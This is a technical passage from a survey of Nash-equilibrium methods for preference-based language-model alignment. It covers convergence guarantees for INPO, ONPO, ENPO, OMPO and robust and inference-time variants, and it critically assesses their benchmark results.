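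Using more comparisons per round restores the faster convergence rate, measured in rounds. If m = T, then v is of order 1/T, the regret stays bounded apart from logarithmic factors, and the gap falls as 1/T. But each response has then been in N = T² comparisons, so the gap is of order 1/√N. Plain updates reach a gap of the same order with one comparison per response in each of N rounds, so optimism reduces the number of policy updates needed but not the number of comparisons.

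The last policy does worse than the average. In a linear approximation of the running example, with 100 comparisons per response in every round, the last optimistic policy starts at a distance of 0.22 from the uniform equilibrium and ends up fluctuating at about 0.14. Its duality gap falls from 0.12 to an average of about 0.09. A smaller step size η doesn't help, because the optimistic update's pull toward the equilibrium and the variance added by each round's noise are both proportional to η². The pull from a KL penalty is proportional to η instead, which is why smaller steps do lower EGPO's noise floor.

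Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, make the last policy of an optimistic method converge despite the noise, but the method needs many samples. Their players always play something very close to the running average of the optimistic learner's outputs, so the last policy is close to that average. However, the learner's update requires payoffs against the opponent's latest output. In phase t, the learner recovers them by taking t times the current payoff estimate minus t − 1 times the previous one. This multiplies the noise by about t, so phase t lasts about t³ rounds to compensate. T phases take about T⁴/4 rounds and reach a gap of order 1/T, so the gap shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds. Their players observe the expected payoff of the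 two mixed strategies instead of one sampled outcome, so this rate isn't directly comparable with those for sampled comparisons below.

### Two kinds of optimism

In much of learning theory, "optimism" means treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the data allow, which is unrelated to predicting the next payoff. A response that has won two of four comparisons then ranks above one that has won 55 of 100, because its true win rate could still be much higher. The learner tries it again to find out whether it is.

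Predicting the next payoff doesn't encourage exploration in this way, since it only extrapolates win rates the learner has already measured. ONPO is optimistic in the predictive sense, and it samples its pairs from the current policy, as INPO does. If a good response never appears in those samples, prediction won't help the learner find it.

Exploratory optimism also conflicts with last-iterate convergence. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods using it occasionally play bad options to learn about them. This hardly affects the total regret, but the last round may be one in which they play a bad option. The paper cites a proof that such methods fail to converge in the last iterate even with only one player.

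### A better response that INPO never samples

Nan and colleagues constructed a small game in which INPO's own sampling isn't enough. The game has one prompt and three responses, M, G and L. G always beats M, M always beats L, and G and L are evenly matched. The reference model nearly always outputs M and gives G and L a probability of ε = e^(−1/(4β)) each.

INPO starts at the reference policy and samples pairs of responses from it. As long as both responses in every pair are M, the two log-ratios in the loss cancel and the loss is (η/2)² for every policy. The proof uses the fact that the reference is then a minimiser, so the next policy can be the reference again. Gradient descent would also stay at the reference, because the gradient of a constant loss is zero.

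The chance of seeing G or L in N pairs is at most 4Nε. At β = 0.01, ε is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so 100 million pairs have less than a 1% chance of including either response. Until one appears, the policy doesn't improve and its regret grows linearly. Always answering G wins nearly every comparison with the reference and incurs a KL penalty of β · log(1/ε) = 1/4, for a score of about 3/4. The reference therefore has a gap of at least about 1/2 even in the regularised game.

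The exponential dependence on 1/β arises because Nan and colleagues choose reference models in which G becomes rarer as β falls but stays common enough for the equilibrium to favour it. For a fixed reference model, INPO needs about 1/ε samples to encounter G, whatever β is, so the result doesn't imply that lowering β makes a given language model exponentially harder to train. It does show that any guarantee for INPO that covers all reference models must include the exponential factor. With text, the relevant probability is that of a kind of response, such as one that asks a clarifying question, because the probabilities of similar responses move together in training.

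### Sending out an explorer

Nan and colleagues' remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), keeps a second policy whose only job is to find informative responses. Each round has three steps:

1. Collect new pairs, with one response from a recent policy and one from the explorer. Then estimate the win rate of every response collected so far against the current policy.
2. Fit the mirror descent update to all these pairs. An extra term rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the current policy's own samples, which keeps it close to the current policy.
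3. Choose the next explorer. For a rival policy π, let ℓ(y) = log(π_t(y)/π(y)). The explorer and the rival together maximise the squared difference between the average of ℓ on the learner's samples and on the explorer's, divided by a constant λ plus the squared differences of ℓ within the stored pairs.

The ratio in the third step is large when two policies agree on the stored pairs but would differ on the explorer's responses. In the three-response game, all policies agree on pairs that contain only M, so the denominator is λ. An explorer that often gives G makes the numerator large, because π_t and the equilibrium policy differ greatly on G. G then soon appears in the data.

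With high probability, ENPO's regret in the regularised game grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound has no factor exponential in 1/β. The theorem assumes a finite set of policies that contains the reference, the equilibrium and the exact update from every policy not already close to equilibrium. It also assumes that no two policies' log-probabilities differ by more than V/β, for a constant V. The bound includes a coefficient that measures how often new data can still be surprising, which is small only if the policies share enough structure.

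The constants are large. At β = 0.01, even with the smallest values the theorem allows for V and this coefficient, the bound becomes informative only after more than 10¹⁶ rounds. At this β, the exponential in the counterexample is e²⁵, about 7 × 10¹⁰, so the guarantee is no practical improvement. At β = 0.001, the exponential rises to about 10¹⁰⁸, while the number of rounds the bound requires grows roughly ten-thousandfold.

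ENPO also needs many comparisons. In round t, it compares each of about t² stored responses with t new opponents, which takes about t³ comparisons in that round and T⁴/4 over T rounds. Nan and colleagues didn't try to reduce this number. Their version for language models replaces the search for an explorer with a less demanding substitute, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### One sampled outcome per round

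A simpler setting shows how much information is lost when preferences are sampled. Two players repeatedly choose among n options in a zero-sum game, and in each round they see one noisy payoff for the options they drew. Ordinary no-regret algorithms give an average policy whose gap falls as t^(−1/2) after t rounds, and no method can do better.

If the players don't see each other's choices, the last policy necessarily converges more slowly than the average policy. Hait and colleagues credit Fiegel and colleagues with showing that the best possible rates for the last policy are t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes the average policy 10,000 rounds, while the last policy takes a million in expectation and 100 million with high probability.

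In preference learning, the trainer controls both players and always knows which two responses the judge compared. Hait and colleagues proved that this is enough to bring the last policy back to t^(−1/2), with high probability. The result is not obvious, because even a learner that sees both choices may have to give bad responses to find out whether its policy is good. In one of their examples, response 1 always beats 2 and ties with 3, while 2 beats 3 slightly more than half the time. A policy that always answers 3 can be exploited only if 2 beats 3 more than half the time. To measure this, the learner has to give response 2, which loses every comparison with 1.

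Their algorithm works in epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each epoch, it estimates the whole payoff table from the previous epoch's data, solves the estimated game with a penalty that grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero, and plays that solution until the epoch ends. The penalty keeps every option in use, so every part of the table gets measured. After t rounds, the policy has changed only about log t times.

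Their theorem gives a gap of order n²/√t, apart from logarithmic factors. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves this to √(n/t). Zhang, also first author on the INPO and ONPO papers, divides play into phases. Each phase starts with a safe pair of policies, whose gap is at most some value g. The players mix this pair with the running average of two auxiliary learners. With high probability, the gap stays below 5g/4 throughout the phase and ends below g/2, and the resulting pair becomes the safe pair for the next phase.

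At Zhang's rate, about n/g² comparisons are enough to reach a gap of g, compared with n⁴/g² for the earlier algorithm. The rate also matches a lower bound, so the factor n is unavoidable for arbitrary payoffs. Zhang takes the lower bound from games that reduce to a single player's choice, but the same reasoning applies to preference games. If one response beats all others 55% of the time and the others tie, the policy has a gap of nearly 0.1 until the algorithm finds that response, and comparisons between other responses don't help identify it.

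With exact win rates, the number of rounds depended on log n, so in the earlier example with 2²⁰⁰ equally likely responses, optimistic updates needed about 2,800 rounds for a gap of 0.1. With sampled comparisons, n/g² is about 10⁶² for the same example. The difference is so large because a round with exact win rates supplies n numbers, while a comparison supplies one bit. No algorithm can learn arbitrary preferences over texts, so any useful guarantee has to assume that similar responses have similar win rates.

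### Preferences that depend on features

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, make such an assumption. Each response has a known list of d features, φ(y), and

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This condition makes the expression change sign when the two responses swap places, so the two win rates sum to 1. The rank of Θ is at most 2r, which means that preferences depend on at most r pairs of combined features.

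A single pair of features can represent either Bradley-Terry preferences or a cycle. With features (R(y), 1), the expression is R(y) − R(y′), as in Bradley-Terry. If the features are points on a circle, the expression is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart, with the right scale, reproduce the running example. The class is therefore much broader than Bradley-Terry, but it requires features known in advance and a single matrix Θ for all prompts.

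Lee and colleagues assume two more things. The learner can compute the exact regularised equilibrium for any estimate of Θ, and it has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. The constant C_min measures the least-covered direction and is at most 1/d. Their "greedy sampling" draws one response from the equilibrium of the currently estimated game and the other from the exploration policy. The regret sums half the regularised duality gap over the rounds, up to a constant factor at most

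min{ d⁴ (log T)²/(β C_min), d² √(T/C_min) · log T }.

The growth is logarithmic because of the penalty. Let e be the size of the estimation error and X half the gap of the estimated equilibrium. An error in Θ has no effect against an opponent with the same policy, since both sides then win half the time under any Θ. X is therefore at most about e · D, where D is now the distance to the best opponent's policy. The penalty also makes the payoff curve around the best opponent, so X ≥ βD²/2. Together, these bounds make X at most of order e²/β. Since e² falls roughly as 1/t, the sum of the gaps over rounds grows only logarithmically. Without a penalty, the gap is of order e and the sum grows as √T.

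The argument works for any penalty with this kind of curvature, not only KL. In simulations with up to 40 responses and 10,000 rounds, the regret followed a logarithmic curve at β = 100 and a square-root curve at β = 0.001.

Lee and colleagues also analyse a method that explores for a fixed period, fits a low-rank Θ and uses the resulting equilibrium policy from then on. Its regret is at most of order √(rT/β)/C_min², or r^(1/3) T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3) when β is very small. The bound depends on d only through C_min and logarithms, which helps when there are many features but few rounds.

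An earlier bound for greedy sampling needed no exploration policy but contained the factor e^(9/β). Nan and colleagues list the new bound as exponential in 1/β too, but the theorem has C_min in place of such a factor. In effect, Lee and colleagues assume the exploration that INPO lacks. Their regret also counts only the equilibrium policy, so bad answers from the exploration policy don't add to it. That is reasonable in training, where nobody has to use those answers.

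Nan and colleagues' second algorithm, BENPO, also reaches logarithmic regret. It estimates the preferences, solves the estimated regularised game, and for each prompt seeks out the responses whose estimated preferences are least certain. This is optimism in the exploratory sense. BENPO needs no exploration policy in advance but, like greedy sampling, relies on an exact solver for the game.

The number of possible texts doesn't appear in any of these bounds, which is the main advantage of using features. But the number of features, d, can also be large. If a language model's internal representation supplies 4,096 features and C_min is as large as possible, the factor d⁴/C_min is d⁵, or about 10¹⁸.

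### Updates, comparisons and gradient steps

In these guarantees, "rounds" can mean policy updates or comparisons, so the next table gives both counts for a gap of g with n responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first two methods compare every response in every round. For ENPO, g is the gap in the regularised game, with β and the set of policies held fixed.

| Method | Policy updates | Comparisons | Which policy |
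|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updates, one comparison per response | 1/g² | n/g² | average |
| Optimistic updates, 1/g comparisons per response | 1/g | n/g² | average |
| Hait and colleagues | log(n/g) | n⁴/g² | last |
| Zhang | n/g² | n/g² | last |
| ENPO | 1/g² | 1/g⁸ | average or best |

The table omits a third quantity, the number of gradient steps. The theorems for SPPO, INPO and ENPO count each update as one operation, however many gradient steps it takes. Those steps can reuse the same comparisons, so a method can need few human judgements but a lot of computing, or the reverse. When a judge model makes the comparisons, they mostly require computing too.

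An SPPO run with the published settings makes three policy updates and about 900 gradient steps. With five responses per prompt, it also makes about 600,000 comparisons. However, the bounds above apply to each prompt separately unless prompts share features, and each prompt gets only ten comparisons per round.

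## Multi-turn dialogue, several players and selection at answer time

The guarantees so far assume two players who each give one response, with fixed win probabilities. With longer dialogues, more players or uncertain preferences, part of the argument no longer holds. Exact updates are easy, however, when choosing among a few finished candidates.

### Dialogues with several turns

In a dialogue, an answer affects the turns that follow. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question half the time and answers directly the other half. The question wins 40% of comparisons at the first turn and the direct answer wins 60%. At the second turn, the dialogue that began with a question wins 70% and the other wins 30%. Over both turns, asking the question wins an average of 1.1 comparisons and answering directly wins 0.9, so an update based only on the first turn would wrongly shift the model toward answering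 directly.

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats a dialogue of H turns as a game. Both players start from the same prompt and hold separate conversations, which a judge compares after every turn. The payoff is the sum of the H win probabilities. The state s is the conversation so far, and the action a is the model's next answer.

This payoff is not linear in the policy, because the chance of reaching a later state is a product of earlier choices. It is linear in the occupancy measure d_h(s, a), the probability that the conversation is in state s at turn h and the model answers a. Their method, Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO), therefore applies the optimistic update to occupancy measures:

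d_{t+1} = the occupancy measure d that maximises η⟨d, 2r_t − r_{t−1}⟩ − D(d, d_t).

Here r_t(s, a) is the win rate of the conversation so far, including answer a, against the opponent's conversation at the same turn, and D is a distance similar to KL. For one choice of D, the solution is a policy update that works backwards from the last turn. With c_h = η/(H − h + 1) and V_{H+1} = 0,

Q_h(s, a) = 2r_t(s, a) − r_{t−1}(s, a) + the average of V_{h+1} over the next state,

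V_h(s) = (1/c_h) · log Σ π_t(a|s) · e^(c_h Q_h(s, a)), summed over a,

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) · e^(c_h Q_h(s, a)).

For small η, V_h(s) is close to the average of Q_h(s, a) over the model's answers, so Q_h is a forecast of the payoff over the rest of the dialogue. With a single turn, the rule reduces to optimistic multiplicative weights.

The duality gap of the averaged occupancy measure falls to ε after at most 10H log(1/d_min)/(ηε) policy updates, for η up to about 0.71. Without the prediction, the method needs 16H⁴ log(1/π_min)/ε² updates. π_min is the smallest probability that the starting model gives to any answer, and d_min is the smallest it gives to any pair of state and answer. Both theorems assume that these minimums are positive, the number of turns is fixed, and the learner computes every win rate and update exactly.

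The optimistic bound depends on H more strongly than it appears to. A state contains all the earlier answers, so d_min is at most the probability of the least likely whole dialogue, and log(1/d_min) grows with the number of turns. With five 200-token answers like those in the earlier example, log(1/d_min) is at least 693. Reaching an average gap of 0.1 per turn then takes about 98,000 updates under the optimistic bound and 5.5 million under the plain one.

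Wu, Viano and colleagues computed the values exactly in ten random gridworlds, small simulated navigation tasks with up to 100 states. OMPO got very close to equilibrium in these tasks after 100 updates, while the plain version needed 2,000.

In most of their language-model experiments, they saved computation by estimating Q_h from the comparison at the current turn alone, which ignores the long-run value. In the clarifying-question example, this would favour the direct answer. When they tested the plain version with values from the whole conversation, it did slightly better for two rounds and about the same after the third. They also compared answers that continued the same conversation, whereas the theory compares separate conversations.

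The experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used the small preference model PairRM as the judge during training. GPT-4o mini rated dialogues from the MT-Bench-101 benchmark out of 10, and the starting model scored 6.22. Step-DPO is a version of DPO that trains on individual steps.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| SPPO | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
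| Step-DPO | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| Plain multi-step version | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| OMPO | same as plain | 6.74 | 6.78 |

Most of the advantage over SPPO comes from training on every turn, since the prediction adds only 0.04 points. In mathematics, where each reasoning step counts as a turn, OMPO raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 85.6% to 87.8% on the GSM8K benchmark and from 55.4% to 57.9% on MATH. The plain version reached 87.3% on GSM8K and matched OMPO on MATH.

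Zhang and colleagues sketch a multi-turn version of ONPO for a judge who compares only finished dialogues. At each state, the value of an answer is the probability that the completed dialogue will beat one produced by the current policy. The two ONPO steps use this value in place of the win rate. Zhang and colleagues did not implement it, because estimating the value normally requires reinforcement learning methods that they consider noisy and computationally demanding.

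They give no convergence guarantee for it either. The value at a state changes with both the opponent and the model's own later answers, so the cancellation behind the 1/T rate does not carry over directly. OMPO avoids this problem because its r_t depends only on the opponent. Its theorem also covers judging only at the end, if every earlier comparison counts as a tie.

### More than two players

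Some interfaces show a user several responses and let the user choose. Drawing k responses from the Nash policy may be no better than drawing one. In the earlier example with a 51% majority for y₁, a rival that answers y₂ still wins 49% of the time, no matter how large k is.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* instead defines a game with k + 1 players who each give one response. A player's payoff is the probability that the user prefers its response to all k others. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time and cannot gain by switching policies. So k draws from the equilibrium policy do at least as well as any rival's single response with probability at least k/(k + 1). No method can guarantee more for every population.

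With k = 2 and identical responses sharing a win equally, the equilibrium policy in the 51% example answers y₁ 53% of the time and y₂ 47%. Any rival then wins exactly one third of the time. A minority smaller than one third would still never see its preferred response. When a user sees only one response, the policy's variety lowers its guarantee to 1/(k + 1), compared with 1/2 for the ordinary Nash policy.

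Low regret no longer leads to a Nash equilibrium of this game. With two players, the average payoff against π_1, …, π_T equals the payoff against the average policy π̄. With k opponents, the payoff depends on a product of k policies, and the average of these products differs from the product of the average policies. The players also change policy together from round to round, so their play is correlated, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires the players to choose independently.

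Low regret still guarantees a coarse correlated equilibrium. If all players follow their policies from the same randomly chosen past round, no player can gain much, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed response. The largest possible gain is exactly the largest regret divided by T, as Ha (2026) notes in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. Finding a true Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players if their payoffs do not sum to a constant, so an efficient general method is unlikely. The alignment game is a special case because it is symmetric, but *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves only that projected gradient ascent must be at a symmetric equilibrium if it stops, not that it ever stops.

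The k-response guarantee holds without an equilibrium, though. In self-play, the learner's payoff is at most 1/(k + 1) in every round, so no fixed rival can average more than 1/(k + 1) + Reg_T/T. A system that picks one past policy at random and draws all k responses from it therefore falls short of k/(k + 1) by at most Reg_T/T. The system must store the past policies, as the finite-time guarantee in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* also requires.

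If every user ranks the responses, a rival does no better against k independent draws from π̄ than it does on average against k draws from one of the separate policies. When a user prefers y to a fraction q of a policy's responses, y beats all k draws from that policy with probability q^k. This is a convex function of q, so the result follows from Jensen's inequality.

Optimistic updates remain fast here. Between rounds, each response's payoff changes by at most k/2 times Δπ_t, the total change in the policy's probabilities. The terms in the earlier regret bound therefore cancel when η ≤ 1/k, and setting η = 1/k gives Reg_T ≤ kD + 1/(4k). With k = 4 and D ≈ 139, the guarantee is within 0.05 of 4/5 after about 11,000 rounds.

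That cancellation works because all the players share one policy. When their policies differ, one player's negative term no longer offsets its own positive term. Ha proved that optimistic Hedge still has bounded regret for a small enough constant step size, so the coarse correlated equilibrium gap falls as 1/T. The proof gives no value for the regret bound or the step size. The best explicit bound for the same rule has an extra factor of log T.

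*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, a concurrent method, uses a different payoff. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, each player receives the average of its separate win rates against the others. The ordinary Nash policy is already a symmetric equilibrium of that game, so solving it offers no stronger guarantee than the two-player game does. If all the players' regrets are small, their average policies are still close to a Nash equilibrium, even when those policies differ from one another, because the payoff is linear in each opponent's policy and the players' payoffs always sum to the same constant. In experiments, training against a varied set of opponent models did better than the two-player method, but those opponents break the game's symmetry, so the training no longer solves the stated game.

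### Uncertain win probabilities

A preference model learned from limited data may have some win probabilities slightly wrong, and an equilibrium can depend on a margin smaller than the error. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, let an adversary choose the opponent's policy ν and also alter the table of win probabilities p. The learner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

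max over π of min over ν and p of J_β(π, ν; p).

The KL divergence between the altered table and the estimated table p⋆, summed over all pairs of responses, must stay within a budget R. A policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its payoff under every table within this budget. The adversary alters the table only to the learner's disadvantage, so the game is no longer symmetric and the learner cannot use a copy of itself as the opponent.

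The worst case is hard to compute because the best ν depends on p and the best p depends on ν. Ahmed and colleagues replace the budget with a price γ on changes to the table, which gives the proxy payoff

F = J_β(π, ν; p) + γ · (KL(p ‖ p⋆) − R).

The learner now chooses π and γ, and the adversary chooses ν and p. All four variables follow an optimistic rule that replaces each gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. The method requires βγ ≥ 1/4, which makes the adversary's problem convex because the curvature of the penalties on ν and p then outweighs the interaction between them.

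For a fixed truncation δ, which keeps every win probability between δ and 1 − δ, the proxy game's duality gap falls as 1/T. In the original problem, the average policy's worst-case value is within

(constant)/(δT) + Rγ_min + δ

of the best possible, where γ_min is the lowest price allowed. Making δ small slows convergence, and the best compromise, δ of order 1/√T, leaves a rate of only 1/√T.

The middle term does not shrink with training. Since γ_min is at least 1/(4β), the term is at least R/(4β). At β = 0.05 and R = 0.2, values that Ahmed and colleagues use in an experiment, this lower bound equals 1, the full range of a win rate. The term disappears only under a further assumption about the best price.

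The constant can also be very large. The logarithm in the KL penalty, which prevented the 1/T proof for ONPO, causes difficulty here too. Ahmed and colleagues control it by keeping the opponent's probabilities above a small multiple of the reference's. That multiple is at most e^(−1/β), so the constant can contain a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.05.

The first experiment by Ahmed and colleagues used 60 games, each with three responses that beat one another in a cycle, one by a slim margin of 1.5 to 4 percentage points and the other two by 25 to 40. With a budget of R = 0.2, the non-robust method, which trusted the estimated table, levelled off 0.032 below the best worst-case value, while robust training came within 0.0014. Robust training solved the adversary's problem exactly here instead of using the four-variable method, and Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their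 experiments verify the guarantees. The choice of budget also matters, since policies trained for R = 0.4 did worse than the non-robust method in every game when the actual budget was 0.05.

For text summarisation, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with sampled responses and single gradient steps. Three judge models that were not used in training compared its summaries with those of Nash-MD at two training budgets. The robust model won 58% to 73% of comparisons in five of the six cases and 49% in the sixth. This is some evidence that robust training helps when the evaluator changes.

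### Choosing among candidates at answer time

A system can also apply these updates to choose among N finished responses. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) do this in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* to improve a model's answers without changing its parameters, so their method also works for models available only through an online service.

Their Nash Mirror Descent answers a prompt in four steps:

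1. Draw N candidates from the base model.
2. Have a preference model estimate the win probability for every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons.
3. Start π_1 and the auxiliary policy ρ_1 as uniform over the candidates. In each round, compute every candidate's win rate r_t(y) against π_t from the table, then set ρ_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) · e^(η r_t(y)) and π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_{t+1}(y) · e^(η r_t(y)).
4. Average π_1, …, π_T and draw the answer from the average.

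The third step is ONPO's rule with η = 1/2. Here the system can compute it exactly, because a policy is a list of N numbers, the normaliser is a sum of N terms, and there is no network to fit. Even the average policy takes almost no memory to store.

For 64 candidates, the 1/T bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 in the estimated game among them after about 180 rounds. Each round is one multiplication by a 64 × 64 table, which takes almost no compute compared with the 2,016 pairwise comparisons. But the system has to generate candidates and compare them again for every new prompt, whereas a trainer makes its comparisons only once.

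The guarantee for the original game depends on two quantities. The first, e, is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the base model. The second, C, measures how well the base model covers the possible responses. Hosseini and colleagues define it as a maximum over all policies, which works out as 1 divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. If N is at least 4C log(2/e) and T is (2 log N + 1/2)/(eC), rounded up, then

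DualGap ≤ 5eC.

Stopping after T rounds accounts for 2eC of this, which is the corrected ONPO bound, (4D + 1)/T, with D = log N. The other 3eC comes from the preference model's errors and from responses missing from the candidates. Solving the candidate game exactly by linear programming, a variant that Hosseini and colleagues call Best-of-Nash, does not remove this part. They also prove that no method can improve on the order eC.

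In the running example, a base model of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has C = 5. With e = 0.02, the theorem requires 93 candidates, 4,278 comparisons and 96 rounds, and guarantees a gap of at most 0.5. For the earlier 200-token response, C is at least 2²⁰⁰, so for free text the bound is meaningless and the required N is impractically large.

With realistic values of N, the candidates may not include the best kind of response. If such a response has a 1% chance under the base model, a set of eight candidates will lack one 92% of the time. The method also can't raise any response's probability to more than N times its value under the base model, which keeps the KL divergence from that model below log N without an explicit penalty.

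Hosseini and colleagues tested both variants on prompts from the TL;DR, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback preference datasets. Both variants substantially improved on the base model, and on TL;DR they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. The results of Nash Mirror Descent barely depended on the step size. This is expected when the updates are exact and require little compute to repeat, because the step size then affects how quickly the average policy approaches equilibrium but not the game being solved.

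## What the language-model experiments show

For free text, trainers can't compute the updates exactly, and most of the guarantees are too weak to predict how a trained model will behave. The practical case for these methods therefore depends on experiments. Most date from 2024 and 2025. Those below used public models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards, and other models acted as judges in both training and evaluation. None of the experiments measured the duality gap.

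### INPO and ONPO on chat benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues used INPO to train a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model for three rounds. They chose the training pairs through tournaments judged by a pairwise preference model, also based on Llama-3-8B. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested ONPO with the same preference model, training a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for five rounds and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three.

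Both sets of experiments used the same benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with its own, and a statistical correction adjusts for answer length. On Arena-Hard, the same judge compares answers to 500 difficult questions with those of a baseline GPT-4 model, without adjusting for length. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The first two scores below are win rates in percent.

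| Experiment | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, Llama-3 | Starting model | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| | Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| | SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| | INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |
| ONPO, Llama-3 | Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 31.9 | 8.34 |
| | SPPO | 38.5 | 32.9 | 8.23 |
| | INPO | 44.2 | 37.0 | 8.28 |
| | ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 |
| ONPO, Mistral | Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 7.35 |
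| | SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 7.51 |
| | INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 7.46 |
| | ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as support for the theory and conclude that ONPO "benefits from an improved bound on the duality gap". The scores show that both methods work well in this setting, but it is much less clear whether the prediction step is responsible.

The published scores have no error bars. If each prompt were an independent win or loss, the standard error would be about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 2.2 on Arena-Hard. The standard error of the difference between two models could reach 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 on Arena-Hard, but it would be smaller if both models tended to win on the same prompts. By this rough measure, INPO's lead over SPPO in the first experiment is clear, as is ONPO's AlpacaEval lead over INPO on Mistral. ONPO's 4.4-point lead on Llama-3 is borderline,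 and its 0.6-point deficit on Arena-Hard is too small to distinguish from noise.

These figures do not account for variation between training runs or experimental set-ups. SPPO's AlpacaEval score with Llama-3 was 5.7 points higher in the ONPO experiments than in the INPO experiments, a larger difference than ONPO's lead over INPO. Two additional rounds of training might explain the higher score.

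Tuning may also have favoured the new methods. Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for each of INPO and ONPO, while in the INPO experiments they ran iterative DPO and SPPO from existing public code. If five settings were equally good, picking the one with the highest AlpacaEval score would raise the reported score by about 2 points on average through noise alone.

Besides using a prediction, ONPO differs from INPO in having no KL penalty and fitting two networks in each round, so the model may move further from its starting point on the same comparisons. A fairer test of the prediction would give both methods the same number of training passes and the same penalty. In the multi-turn experiments with OMPO, where the version without the prediction was a closer match, the prediction added only 0.04 points out of 10.

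The KL penalty itself seems to have a small effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from INPO, the AlpacaEval score fell from 42.6 to 41.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 37.8 to 36.5. Scores also fell on all three benchmarks when a reward model supplied the training preferences. The scores fell in all six comparisons, but these came from only two pairs of trained models. *RSPO* (2025) adds a separate regularisation term to the squared self-play loss, so researchers can study the choice of penalty more systematically by changing its type and keeping the rest of the method the same.

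### Gains without cyclic preferences

The reward-model runs also help show whether general preferences matter, because a reward model rules out cyclic preferences. With a reward model as the training judge, INPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and iterative DPO scored 28.3. With the pairwise preference model, they scored 42.6 and 28.5. About two thirds of INPO's lead remained when the training game had no cycles.

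Zhang and colleagues see the better results with the preference model as evidence for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. But a pairwise model may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to cyclic preferences.

INPO's advantage was smaller when training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through RLHF. INPO led SPPO by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval, down from 9.8, and by 4.6 on Arena-Hard, down from 8.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier training left less room for improvement. The average across six academic benchmarks rose only from 57.8 to 57.9, and the score for following explicit instructions fell from 47.6 to 42.6.

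High AlpacaEval scores need not reflect general ability. INPO's 8-billion-parameter model beat Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval, 42.6 to 40.5, but trailed it on Arena-Hard, 37.8 to 60.4. The preference training may partly have taught the model a style that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, rates highly. AlpacaEval's length correction adjusts for response length but not for other features of style, such as formatting or tone.

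### Repeated runs and measured costs

Nan and colleagues provide the most careful comparison of resource use, although INPO is the only earlier self-play method they include. They compared INPO with DENPO, the language-model version of their exploratory method ENPO, and with XPO, a variant of DPO with an exploration bonus. All three started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained for three rounds on 20,000 prompts per round. The training preferences came from a reward model, so they again had no cycles.

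Like EGPO, DENPO compares each candidate response with fresh responses from the current policy, so its labels remain valid when a pair includes a response from its explorer. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Method | η | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 34.8 | 28.6 | 36.4 |
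| XPO | – | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 40.8 ± 0.6 | 45.3 ± 2.6 |
| INPO | 133 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| INPO | 1,067 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 17.7 ± 5.4 |
| DENPO | 133 | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

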